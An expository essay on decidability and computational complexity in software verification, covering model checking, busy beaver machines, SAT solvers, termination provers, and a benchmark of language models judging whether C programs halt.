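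A Petri net can have infinitely many states, yet its reachability problem is decidable. Petri nets are a simple model of processes that share resources. A net consists of places that hold tokens, and rules that remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. One place might hold a token for each free printer. The reachability problem is to determine whether the rules can lead from one arrangement of tokens to another. The number of tokens may grow without limit, but Ernst Mayr published an algorithm for the problem in 1981.

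Theorists proved in 2021 that the worst-case running time of Petri-net reachability grows like the Ackermann function. In one common version, this function's first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and its fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. For the hardest nets, this is no better in practice than undecidability. But the problem is still decidable, so having infinitely many states doesn't by itself make a problem undecidable.

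Whether a machine's properties are decidable depends on how it can use its unlimited memory. A Petri net has no rule that applies only when a place is empty. With such rules, nets can compute anything a Turing machine can, and reachability becomes undecidable. Pressler himself mentions another exception, the pushdown automaton, which is a finite program with an unlimited stack that it can access only from the top. Many of its properties are decidable, but a second stack would make it as powerful as a Turing machine.

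So his claim holds for halting and tiling but not in general. Even for these two, the undecidability theorem does not follow from the bounded result just by letting n grow. Stockmeyer and Meyer write, more accurately, that the lower-bound proof for a bounded problem "parallels" the undecidability proof for the original one.

### Languages in which every program halts

Total programming languages allow only programs that halt, but that guarantee doesn't make other questions about the programs easy to answer. Pressler points out that we could give every loop in an ordinary program a counter that stops it after 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. The program would then always halt, but nobody could tell the difference, because no computer could finish that many rounds in a practical amount of time. Such a trivial change can't make every program easy to verify, so a guarantee of halting isn't enough to make verification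 easy.

Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie, who later created C, studied a very simple total language in 1967. Their LOOP programs can set a variable to zero, add 1 to it, copy it, and repeat a block of instructions. The number of repetitions is the value of a variable when the loop begins, and nothing inside the loop can change that number. This is a LOOP program in slightly friendlier notation:

```
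y = 1;
loop x {
    w = y; y = 1;
    loop w {
        z = 0;
        loop y { z = z + 1; z = z + 1; }
        y = z;
    }
}
```

The innermost loop doubles y. The middle loop repeats the doubling, so it replaces y with 2 to the power of its old value, and the outer loop does this x times. For x = 4 the result is 65,536. For x = 5 it is 2 to the power 65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The program builds this number by adding ones, so it needs at least 2 to the power 65,536 steps.

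Meyer and Ritchie showed how to compute an upper bound on the running time of any LOOP program from its text, mainly from how deeply its loops are nested. One level of loops allows only linear growth, two allow exponential growth, and three allow towers of exponents like the one above. The bound is always correct, but with three levels it is usually far too large to be useful.

The lower bound for bounded halting also holds in a total language that can express the checker. If `haltsBy` can be written in the language, so can `contraryBy`, with a loop of N rounds in place of the infinite loop.

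Stricter languages put tighter limits on how much computation a single run can take. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook designed one in which every program finishes in polynomial time. But this language can still express a version of `watch`, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether some input crashes it.

### A problem too large for the universe

Most lower bounds in complexity theory describe what happens as inputs grow, so they may not rule out solving a problem at practical sizes. A lower bound of 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it only reaches a million steps when n is nearly 14,000. Stockmeyer and Meyer wanted to show that a problem is infeasible even for inputs that fit in a paragraph.

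WS1S is a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "for every finite set, there is a number larger than all its members". Algorithms that decide whether such statements are true have existed since about 1960, but Meyer proved in 1972 that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time they need.

Stockmeyer and Meyer measured difficulty by the number of logic gates in a Boolean circuit rather than by time, because when inputs have a fixed maximum length, a machine could store every answer in a table and look up the right one as fast as it can read the input. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides all statements of up to 610 symbols, or 3,660 bits at six bits per symbol, has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. They estimated that the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons.

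The proof starts from the fact that functions on a few hundred bits far outnumber small circuits, so some of these functions need enormous circuits. A fairly short statement can define one such function and express that its value on a particular input is 1. A circuit that decides every statement of that length can therefore compute the function, so it must be at least as large as the function requires.

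A circuit that uses random bits and is right with probability at least two-thirds still needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to decide statements of up to 614 symbols. This bound applies to circuits that handle every such statement, however, and many individual statements are easy to decide.

### When an infinite machine is the better model

Finite memory makes halting decidable, as programmers who deny that the halting theorem matters in practice correctly point out, but the general method of searching through the machine's states is infeasible even for a kilobyte. It is often more useful to treat memory as unlimited, much as engineers treat water as continuous although it consists of molecules. A proof that a sorting algorithm works on lists of any length covers every list that fits in a laptop, provided that the program implements the algorithm faithfully, and the proof is far shorter than a search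 through the laptop's states.

Turing saw his own machines this way. In the 1947 lecture that Pressler quotes, he said that infinite memory had been essential to his theoretical arguments. He described computers such as the ACE, which he had designed, as "practical versions of this same type of machine".

The infinite model can also give wrong answers. With unlimited whole numbers, `search` stops if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but with Java's 32-bit integers it never stops, whether the conjecture is true or not. x + 1 is greater than x for every whole number, but not for the largest `int`. An analyst looking for overflow errors therefore needs a model with the real word size.

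A finite model of a small device can be both accurate and quick to analyse. A controller with 40 bits of memory has about 10¹² states, which a program could go through in under 20 minutes at a billion a second. Model checkers, tools that explore a system's states automatically, can often handle much larger systems because they do not have to visit the states one at a time.

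## Find the complexity class of the bounded question

Counting states shows how long it would take to check them all, but a better method might need far fewer steps. The question's complexity class takes every possible method into account. Computer scientists have worked out these classes in detail for model checking, the task of deciding whether a finite system has a given property. The class depends on the property and on how the input describes the system.

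### Checking a state graph

The simplest description of a system is a state graph. It lists every state, labels each one with the basic facts that hold in it, and has an arrow for each possible step. For a lift, these facts might be "the doors are open" and "the lift is moving". A temporal property is a statement about how such facts change over time, such as "the lift never moves with its doors open".

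Temporal properties are commonly written in computation tree logic (CTL) or linear temporal logic (LTL). CTL describes the choices available at each state, so it can express "whatever has happened so far, the lift can still return to the ground floor". LTL describes one run at a time, so it can express "if passengers press the button infinitely often, the lift arrives infinitely often". Neither logic can express the other's example.

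A CTL checker works from the smallest parts of a formula outwards. To find the states from which the lift can return to the ground floor, it marks all the ground-floor states, then repeatedly marks every state with an arrow to a marked state until it finds no more. Each part of the formula needs about one pass over the graph, so the time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the graph. Checking a ten-symbol formula on a graph with a million states and arrows takes about ten million steps.

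An LTL checker first turns the formula into a machine that recognises the runs that violate it, which can have 2ᵏ states for a formula of k symbols. The checker then runs this machine alongside the system and looks for a loop that would let a violation continue forever. The time is still linear in the size of the graph but exponential in the length of the formula. For a graph with a million states and arrows, a formula of ten symbols takes about a billion steps, and one of 40 symbols could take 35 years at a billion steps a second.

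LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, but this hardness comes from long formulas. *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2005) points out that in practice formulas are short and graphs are huge, which is why people often say that "model checking is in linear time". The hardness also depends on the shape of the graph. *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard only if the graph has two different loops that a run can keep switching between. Without such loops, the problem is in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a witness that is quick to check.

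### Twenty components with ten states each

Engineers almost always describe a system's components instead of writing out its state graph by hand. The state of the whole system is the combination of its components' states. Twenty components with ten states each have only 200 states in total, but those states can combine in 10²⁰ ways. Checking a billion combinations a second would take about 3,200 years, and storing one bit for each would take 12.5 million terabytes. Each additional ten-state component multiplies both figures by ten.

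This growth is called state explosion. The size of the description is the sum of the sizes of the components, but the state graph can be as large as their product. A system may never reach most of these combinations. For example, twenty ten-position dials that always turn together reach only ten. But working out which combinations are reachable is the same problem the checker was meant to solve.

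Variables have the same effect as components. A program with 80 true/false variables fits on a page and can have 2⁸⁰ states, or about 10²⁴.

### Checking from the program text

A succinct representation is a short text that describes a much larger graph. Only a tiny fraction of large graphs have one, because there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 bits, while the number of ways to give each of 2³⁰ states a single next state has almost ten billion digits. Graphs that come from short programs are therefore unusual, and an algorithm that reads the text might exploit whatever sets them apart instead of searching the graph.

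In the worst case, it probably can't. Deciding from the text of a finite-state program whether it can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a checker can search the graph without storing it, using a method Walter Savitch published in 1970. The checker tries every state as a possible midpoint between the start and the target, then checks each half the same way. For the 20 components, this takes 67 levels of halving and about two kilobytes of memory. It could also take 10¹³⁶⁰ steps, far more than an ordinary search, but PSPACE limits only memory.

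The problem is PSPACE-hard because any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory has a succinct state graph, and the program answers "yes" exactly when that graph has a path from its starting state to a "yes" state. A fast checker would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* quotes Philippe Schnoebelen, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, as saying it "can now be called an empirical fact" that succinct graphs are no simpler to check than arbitrary ones. Pressler takes him to mean that this holds in many real-world cases as well as in the worst case. But Schnoebelen's evidence consists of worst-case results for a range of problem types, from reachability to equivalence. These results don't establish how hard it is to check the programs that people actually write, and tools such as satisfiability solvers often do much better on those programs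 than the worst case would suggest.

### A hard program without loops

The game with six switches from the first section comes from a program that Pressler uses to show how little a language needs before checking becomes hard. It has only true/false values and function calls:

```
A()                 = B(false) and B(true)
B(a)                = C(a, false) or C(a, true)
C(a, b)             = D(a, b, false) and D(a, b, true)
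D(a, b, c)          = E(a, b, c, false) or E(a, b, c, true)
E(a, b, c, d)       = F(a, b, c, d, false) and F(a, b, c, d, true)
F(a, b, c, d, e)    = X(a, b, c, d, e, false) or X(a, b, c, d, e, true)
X(a, b, c, d, e, f) = ((a and b) or c) and not d and (e or f)
```

Each function from A to F tries both settings of the next switch. When the first player chooses, the function joins the two results with "and", because the second player must be able to win either way. When the second player chooses, it uses "or", because one winning setting is enough. `A()` is therefore true exactly when the second player can always win. Here it is false, because the first player can turn off a and c. In logical terms, the program computes whether a quantified formula is true: for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d, and so on.

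The program has no loops, and no function calls itself, even indirectly, so it always finishes. The difficulty comes from the doubling on each line. A full run calls A once, B twice, C four times and finally X 64 times. A version with 60 switches would have only 61 lines, but it could call X 2⁶⁰ times, which would take about 37 years at a billion calls a second.

We can translate any quantified formula of this kind into such a program in polynomial time, and deciding whether these formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. Godefroid and Yannakakis give an almost identical program in *Analysis of Boolean Programs* and prove that reachability is PSPACE-complete for programs with true/false variables and no recursion, even if the programs have no loops and never make a random choice. With recursion, reachability is EXPTIME-complete.

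The program is hard to check because its functions take arguments. If B, C and the rest took none, a checker could work out each function's result once and reuse it at every call. But the 64 calls to X all have different arguments, so the checker has no result to reuse. Godefroid and Yannakakis show that the complexity class drops if functions pass each other only a little information, however complicated they are inside.

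### Treating the number of components as fixed

A system might have only a few components, each with many states. Parameterised complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed, is the study of whether a problem becomes easy when one quantity, such as the number of components, stays small. That quantity is called the parameter.

Suppose there are k components and their descriptions have total size n. Searching all combinations of their states takes roughly nᵏ steps, which is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with every component. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c is the same for every k. If 20 components each doubled from 10 states to 20, an algorithm that took 2ᵏ × n² steps would take four times as long, while the number of combinations would grow about a million-fold.

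Some NP-complete problems are fixed-parameter tractable, such as deciding whether a network contains a loop through exactly k points. Deciding whether a network contains k points that are all directly connected to each other does not seem to be fixed-parameter tractable.

Demri and colleagues took the number of components and the length of the property as the parameter and showed that model checking is very probably not tractable in this sense. They proved this by building a Turing machine with k squares of tape out of k + 2 components. Each square has a component that stores its symbol, and the other two components store the machine's current instruction and the position of its reading head. All the components move together, and each joint move carries out one step of the machine. The components can reach a certain combination of states if and only if the machine accepts within its k squares.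 A model-checking algorithm taking f(k) × nᶜ steps could therefore determine whether such machines accept, and theorists have strong reasons to doubt that an algorithm this fast exists.

The result still holds under several restrictions, for example when components never have a choice of next step. Even some properties that concern only a fixed number of future steps remain hard, though less so.

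### Does correctness decompose?

Pressler calls this result profound and summarizes it as "Correctness doesn't decompose", meaning that dividing a program into modules cannot in general reduce the effort of proving it correct. The qualification "in general" matters because engineers do verify many systems one component at a time.

Suppose that the 20 ten-state components are computers sharing a printer, and that a 21-state server tracks whether the printer is free or which computer has it. Two computers can never print at once if each computer prints only between receiving permission and giving it back, and the server never gives permission to one computer while another still has it. We can check each computer and the server separately, which covers 221 states in total, while the combined system could have 2.1 × 10²¹.

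Assume-guarantee reasoning is a more general version of this method. An analyst verifies each component assuming the others behave in a certain way, then verifies that they do. The hard part is finding assumptions that are simple enough to check and strong enough to prove the property. The theorem implies that, unless theorists are badly mistaken, no method can do this efficiently for every system, but assume-guarantee reasoning can still work for systems designed for it.

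Pressler's evidence is the Goldbach program. `isPrime` is correct and `findPair` adds only a few simple lines, yet nobody has proved that `findPair` never crashes. This shows that a correct module does not always make the whole program easy to verify. But decomposition did help with the 32-bit version. Because `isPrime` only decides whether a number is prime, we could replace it with a sieve without looking at `findPair` again, which cut the check from over 700 years to about six seconds.

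In other cases, a checker can exploit the division into modules automatically. Alur's *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* gives the example of a digital clock. The top module has 24 boxes, one for each hour. Each box refers to the same minutes module, which has 60 boxes, and each of those refers to the same seconds module, which has 60 states. The description has 144 parts, but the full state graph has 86,400 states. A checker needs to search the seconds module only once, because it works the same way at every minute of the day.

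What happens inside one of the clock's modules does not depend on where it is used, whereas in the systems Demri and colleagues studied, what one component can do next may depend on the states of all the others. So the theorem shows that for some kinds of interaction between components, no efficient method works, but it doesn't show that modularity is useless.

### Features that add more cost and less cost

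Variables, concurrent components and hierarchy (the kind of nesting used in the clock) can each make a description exponentially shorter than its state graph. For example, a chain of 40 modules, each containing the next one twice, unfolds into about a trillion states. But checking reachability in a hierarchical machine takes only polynomial time, because the checker searches each module at most once for each of its entry points.

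Recursive functions need a call stack, which records where each call returns. The stack can grow without limit, so the state graph may be infinite. Checking reachability still takes only polynomial time if the program has no variables. *Analysis of Recursive State Machines* gives a bound of nθ², where n is the size of the machine and θ depends on how many entries and exits each module has. The smaller of those two counts is taken for each module, and θ is the largest of the results. If every module has a single entry, the time is linear.

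The table compares the computational resources needed to decide whether a system can reach a given state. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

| How the system is described | Size of the state graph | Class of the problem | Is there a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain state graph | Same as the description | In P | Yes |
| Hierarchy | Up to exponential | In P | Yes |
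| One call stack, no variables | Can be infinite | In P | Yes |
| True/false variables | Up to exponential | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Concurrent components | Up to exponential | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Hierarchy with variables | Up to exponential | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| One call stack with variables | Can be infinite | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Hierarchy and concurrency nested in each other | Up to doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete | No |
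| Two call stacks that interact | Can be infinite | Undecidable | No algorithm at all |

A feature that is easy to analyze on its own can lose that advantage when combined with another. Reachability is easy for one hierarchical machine but becomes PSPACE-complete when two of them must move in step. Alur explains that two such machines can together check a whole computation, one checking the odd-numbered steps and the other the even-numbered steps.

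How much hierarchy helps also depends on the property being checked. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines* gives algorithms that check LTL properties in time polynomial in the size of the hierarchical description. CTL is harder because whether a CTL formula holds at a module's exit can depend on where the module returns to. The checker may then need a separate copy of the module for each different return context, up to 2ᵈ copies for a module with d exits. CTL model checking is PSPACE-complete for hierarchical machines, with or without variables.

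### Proved and conditional lower bounds

The last column of the table mixes two kinds of claim. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that EXPTIME is strictly larger than P. The same is true of EXPSPACE-complete problems, since EXPSPACE contains EXPTIME.

For NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, the corresponding claim is conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. That P differs from PSPACE is the safer assumption. PSPACE contains NP, so if P equalled PSPACE it would also equal NP, but P could equal NP and still be smaller than PSPACE. PSPACE must differ from at least one of P and EXPTIME, because those two differ from each other, but we don't know which.

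Pressler writes that variables and concurrency increase the work of checking by as much as they shorten the description, that is, exponentially. Reachability has been proved PSPACE-complete, but nobody has shown that it takes exponential time. Most experts would be astonished by a polynomial-time algorithm, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Aaronson reported in 2026 shows that widely held assumptions about running times can be wrong.

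Demri and colleagues have a conditional result for reachability and an unconditional one for bisimilarity, the problem of deciding whether two systems can match each other's moves forever. They note that proving the reachability result unconditionally would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. Bisimilarity is among the hardest problems that take polynomial time for each fixed k, and theorists have proved that those hardest problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. So no algorithm can decide bisimilarity in f(k) × nᶜ steps, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

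### What the input size measures

The most common mistake with complexity classes is to name the class without saying what the size of the input measures. As we saw, bounded halting is in P if we write the time limit in unary and EXPTIME-complete if we write it in binary. In model checking, the input can be a state graph or a much shorter description of one. *Complexity Results for Model Checking* covers both cases. Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the graph, but the graph may be exponentially larger than the description, so that bound can be exponential in the size of the description.

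For the 20 components with ten states each, "can the system reach this state?" has three correct answers about its cost:

| What the input size measures | Size here | Cost of the general problem |
|---|---|---|
| States of the whole system | 10²⁰ | Linear, if each state has only a few next steps |
| States listed in the components | 200 | PSPACE-complete |
| States listed in the components, with their number fixed at 20 | 200 | Polynomial, but with an exponent of about 20 |

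Someone who hears only that model checking takes linear time may expect a tool to handle any program that fits on a page. A computer can go through all the states of the 40-bit controller, but someone may give up on a system that small after hearing only that model checking is PSPACE-complete.

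## Compare theorems about all programs with the programs at hand

Complexity classes, like undecidability, describe a whole family of inputs. A question about a single program can be decided by an algorithm that just outputs the correct answer, so calling one program PSPACE-complete makes no more sense than calling it undecidable. A table of correct answers does the same for any finite list of programs.

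The hard part is finding out which answers belong in the table, because each answer requires a finished run or a proof. For some programs, every proof may be too long to find, and for others, no proof exists from the usual axioms of mathematics.

Proofs may have to be long even in very simple logic. Take formulas made of true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". If a formula is true under every setting of its variables, we can prove it by checking each setting, but 300 variables have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every such true formula if and only if NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt. Pressler cites this result in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* to explain why a correct program may have no feasible proof of correctness. But this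 is also a result about all formulas. We could add any one true formula to a proof system as an axiom and then prove it in one line, so no single formula needs a long proof in every system.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Most mathematicians accept the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually along with the axiom of choice. A program can list everything that follows from ZF and stop if it ever derives a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this program runs forever. But Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that the program runs forever, even with the axiom of choice added.

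Researchers compete to build the smallest Turing machine of this kind, measured by the number of states in its rule table. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described the first explicit one, with 7,910 states. It relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by the community that works on these machines, the record had fallen to 432 states by August 2025. It fell four more times in October 2026, partly because people used ChatGPT to find smaller machines and Claude to write machine-checked proofs about them. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the latest record, 215 states, on 21 October.

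Pressler wrote when the record was 1,919 states, which he compared to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. He concluded that mathematics can never prove what such a program does, which is too strong because the limit applies to one particular set of axioms. If we add the axiom "ZF is consistent", which anyone who trusts ZF already believes, we can prove in a few lines that the machine never halts. People also designed these machines to have unprovable behavior, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary code has this problem.

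Much smaller machines can encode famous open questions. A 25-state counterpart of the loop `search` halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that others have verified this machine's construction in Lean. A preprint from September 2026 describes a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If the proof Alpöge announced in November is right, that machine runs forever, and this is now a theorem about one program that no general method could have supplied.

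### The fifth busy beaver value

The busy beaver value S(n), which Pressler calls f(n), is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states can take, here for machines with two symbols that start on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n, but people can still work out individual values. By 1983 they had proved that the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

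Blanchard and colleagues proved this by showing that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. A five-state rule table can be filled in 16.7 trillion ways. To avoid checking each one, the proof starts with an almost empty table and fills in a rule only when the run first reaches it. If a run never reaches a certain rule, one machine can stand for all the ways of filling it in. The proof also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. These two steps left 181,385,789 machines.

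| Method | Machines settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine and look for a halt or a repeat | 175,373,810 | 96.7% |
| Track which short blocks of symbols can appear on the tape | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Describe the possible tapes in more detail | 6,617 | 0.004% |
| Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Reuse the proof for a nearly identical machine | 24 | 0.00001% |
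| Write an individual proof | 13 | 0.000007% |

The method in the top row settled about 48 million machines that halt quickly and 127 million that repeat themselves. Some of the repeating machines return to the same configuration. Others repeat a pattern while moving along the tape, like a machine that writes 1, moves right and repeats those steps forever.

For most of the rest, the proof uses a set of configurations that is larger than the set the machine visits but easier to describe. The proof shows that this larger set contains the starting configuration, that no step leads out of it, and that it contains no halting configuration, so the machine never halts. The block-tracking method builds such a set by recording which short blocks of symbols can occur on each side of the reading head, but not how the blocks fit together.

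Every general method failed on thirteen machines. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then settles into a loop. At a billion steps a second, simulating it to that point would take about 10³⁵ years. Another, Skelet #17, runs a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. The machine-checked proof that it never halts is nearly 7,000 lines long. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, wrote a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsolved, but its 6,000 lines of undocumented code were hard for others to check.

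The final proof is written for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq both runs the enumeration and checks the reasoning, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, reports that contributors finished translating the proof to Lean in July 2026 and used Claude for most of the translation.

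Two simple methods settled 99.996% of the machines, which would be an excellent result for a tool that only has to help with most programs. This did not establish S(5), because a single unsolved machine could have run longer than the known champion before halting. Whether a tool's success rate is high enough therefore depends on whether the task requires it to handle most programs or all of them.

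### What blocks the sixth value

Researchers have settled almost all of the about 33 billion six-state machines to check. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September lists 797 unsolved machines, not counting equivalent ones, down from 964 earlier that month. It credits AI solvers with a large part of the progress. According to BusyBeaverWiki, contributors have run every remaining machine for at least 10¹³ steps, so running them a little longer is unlikely to help.

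Some of the remaining machines encode difficult mathematics. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

Antihydra halts if its sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers came up like coin flips, the chance of this ever happening would be less than one in 10²²⁴,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, given how far people have already followed the sequence. But the sequence isn't random, so this small probability doesn't prove that Antihydra never halts. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model can give a halting probability of 1 for a machine that provably never halts. They expect the Antihydra problem to be very hard because it resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling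 odd ones and adding one.

Another obstacle is that some halting machines run far too long to simulate. The current six-state champion takes more steps than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Researchers had to find shortcuts through its run to learn that it halts, and another unsolved machine might run even longer. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value, though they admit to following a tradition of such predictions.

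### Satisfiability solvers on large formulas

Nobody designed the five-state machines to do anything useful, so they are a poor guide to software. People have proved large, useful programs correct, including the C compiler CompCert. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert helped Airbus reduce the worst-case running time of some software by 12%. Pressler himself suggests that the programs people write may have patterns that make verification practical, and he calls for empirical research to find them.

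Satisfiability solvers provide some of the best evidence that such patterns exist. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some setting of true/false variables makes a given formula true. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet verification tools rely on it heavily. To check whether a program can crash within 20 rounds of a loop, a tool can use a true/false variable for each bit of each program variable in each round, then write a formula that is true exactly when those bits describe a run that crashes. If no setting satisfies the formula, the program can't crash within 20 rounds.

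Such formulas can have millions of variables, and solvers often solve them in minutes. Pressler notes that the simplest algorithm, which tries every setting, takes time that is exponential only in the number of variables and linear in the length of the formula. This doesn't explain why solvers work, because even a thousand variables have far too many settings to try.

Modern solvers avoid most of the settings by learning from contradictions, a technique that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. Suppose a formula contains these three conditions among many others:

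- if a is true, then b is true
- if a is true, then c is true
- b and c are not both true

The solver has already assigned values to 50 unrelated variables and now sets a to true. Then b and c must both be true, which contradicts the third condition. The solver traces the contradiction back to a alone and adds a new condition, "a is false", for the rest of the search. Without this condition, it might run into the same contradiction again for up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of those 50 variables.

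Learning helps when contradictions involve few variables, and researchers have tried to identify what makes this common in industrial formulas. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed that many formulas have a small backdoor, a set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy to solve once they have the right values. In a planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of 12, which have only 4,096 possible settings. But finding a small backdoor can be hard, so its existence doesn't explain how a solver exploits it.

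Other researchers have looked at community structure, in which variables form clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Formulas from software plausibly have this structure, because a function's variables interact mostly with each other. Zack Newsham and colleagues found in 2014 that community structure predicted running times better than the number of variables or conditions did. But in 2016 Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved that SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with strong community structure. They also showed how to generate random clustered formulas that almost always require exponentially long proofs of the kind that solvers produce. Community structure can therefore be at most part of the explanation, and there is still no accepted way to predict reliably from a formula how long a solver will need.

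Some formulas are hard for solvers but easy for people. For example, if eleven pigeons are put in ten holes, at least two must share a hole. A solver that only learns conditions in the way described above cannot count the pigeons, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the proofs it needs grow exponentially with the number of holes. Systems that allow new variables to be defined during a proof have short proofs, so the difficulty here comes more from the method than from the problem.

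Random formulas can also be very hard. When each condition involves three randomly chosen variables and there are about 4.3 conditions per variable, solvers may fail on formulas with fewer than a thousand variables. They also do badly on formulas that encode the multiplication of large unknown numbers or a well-designed cryptographic function. The number of variables is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and an analyst has to run the solver to find out how hard a formula is.

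Solvers can also succeed but produce proofs too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, though a computer could check it.

### How termination provers work

Termination provers try to decide whether programs halt, even though Turing's theorem is usually thought to make this impossible. They search for particular kinds of proof and give up if they find none. The most common proof uses a ranking function, which computes a whole number from the program's variables. This number is never negative during a loop and decreases in every iteration. It can decrease only a finite number of times, so the loop must end.

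This function finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by repeated subtraction:

```
int gcd(int a, int b) {
    while (a != b) {
        if (a > b) a = a - b;
        else       b = b - a;
    }
    return a;
}
```

If a and b start positive, they stay positive. Neither number decreases in every round, but their sum does, so a + b is a ranking function. For example, 12 and 18 become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, while the sum goes from 30 to 18 to 12.

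A prover can find this function automatically. It starts with a template such as p × a + q × b + r and tries to find values of p, q and r that keep the result nonnegative and reduce it by at least 1 in both branches. When a loop's conditions and updates are linear, as they are here, standard algorithms for linear inequalities can find suitable values in polynomial time, or show that none exist if the variables may be fractions. Programs with nested loops often need a list of ranking functions, in which later ones may increase whenever an earlier one decreases.

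The proof fails if a is 0 and b is 5, because the loop then subtracts 0 from b forever. To prove that a program doesn't terminate, a tool looks for a set of states that some run enters and never has to leave, in this case the states with a = 0 and b > 0. The busy beaver proofs used sets of configurations for the same purpose.

The absence of a ranking function of one type doesn't mean that a loop runs forever. The Collatz conjecture concerns a loop that is about as short as the one in `gcd`:

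```
while (x > 1) {
    if (x % 2 == 0) x = x / 2;
    else            x = 3 * x + 1;
}
```

No template that tools commonly use works for this loop. Programmers rarely write such loops, though, because they normally have a reason to expect a loop to finish, such as a counter or a shrinking list. A tool has a good chance of finding the same reason.

### Language models and 2,328 C programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models can do the same job on 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for verification tools. About two-thirds of the programs halt on every input, and the others run forever on at least one input. A model that answers that a program can run forever must also provide a witness, a graph describing a path into an infinite loop. A separate tool then checks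 whether the program can follow that path.

The scoring penalises mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

One bad mistake cancels 16 correct answers, so a model can score higher by answering "unknown" when it is unsure. Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers from each model for every program. They scored single answers, then repeated the scoring with ten answers, counting the result as "unknown" unless all the answers other than "unknown" agreed.

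| Model | Score with one answer | Score if ten must agree | Correct "does not terminate" answers with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

PROTON won the competition with 3,685 out of a possible 4,079 points, followed by UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. GPT-5 and Claude would therefore have come second and third. GPT-4o, the only model tested that does not reason at length before answering, did far worse.

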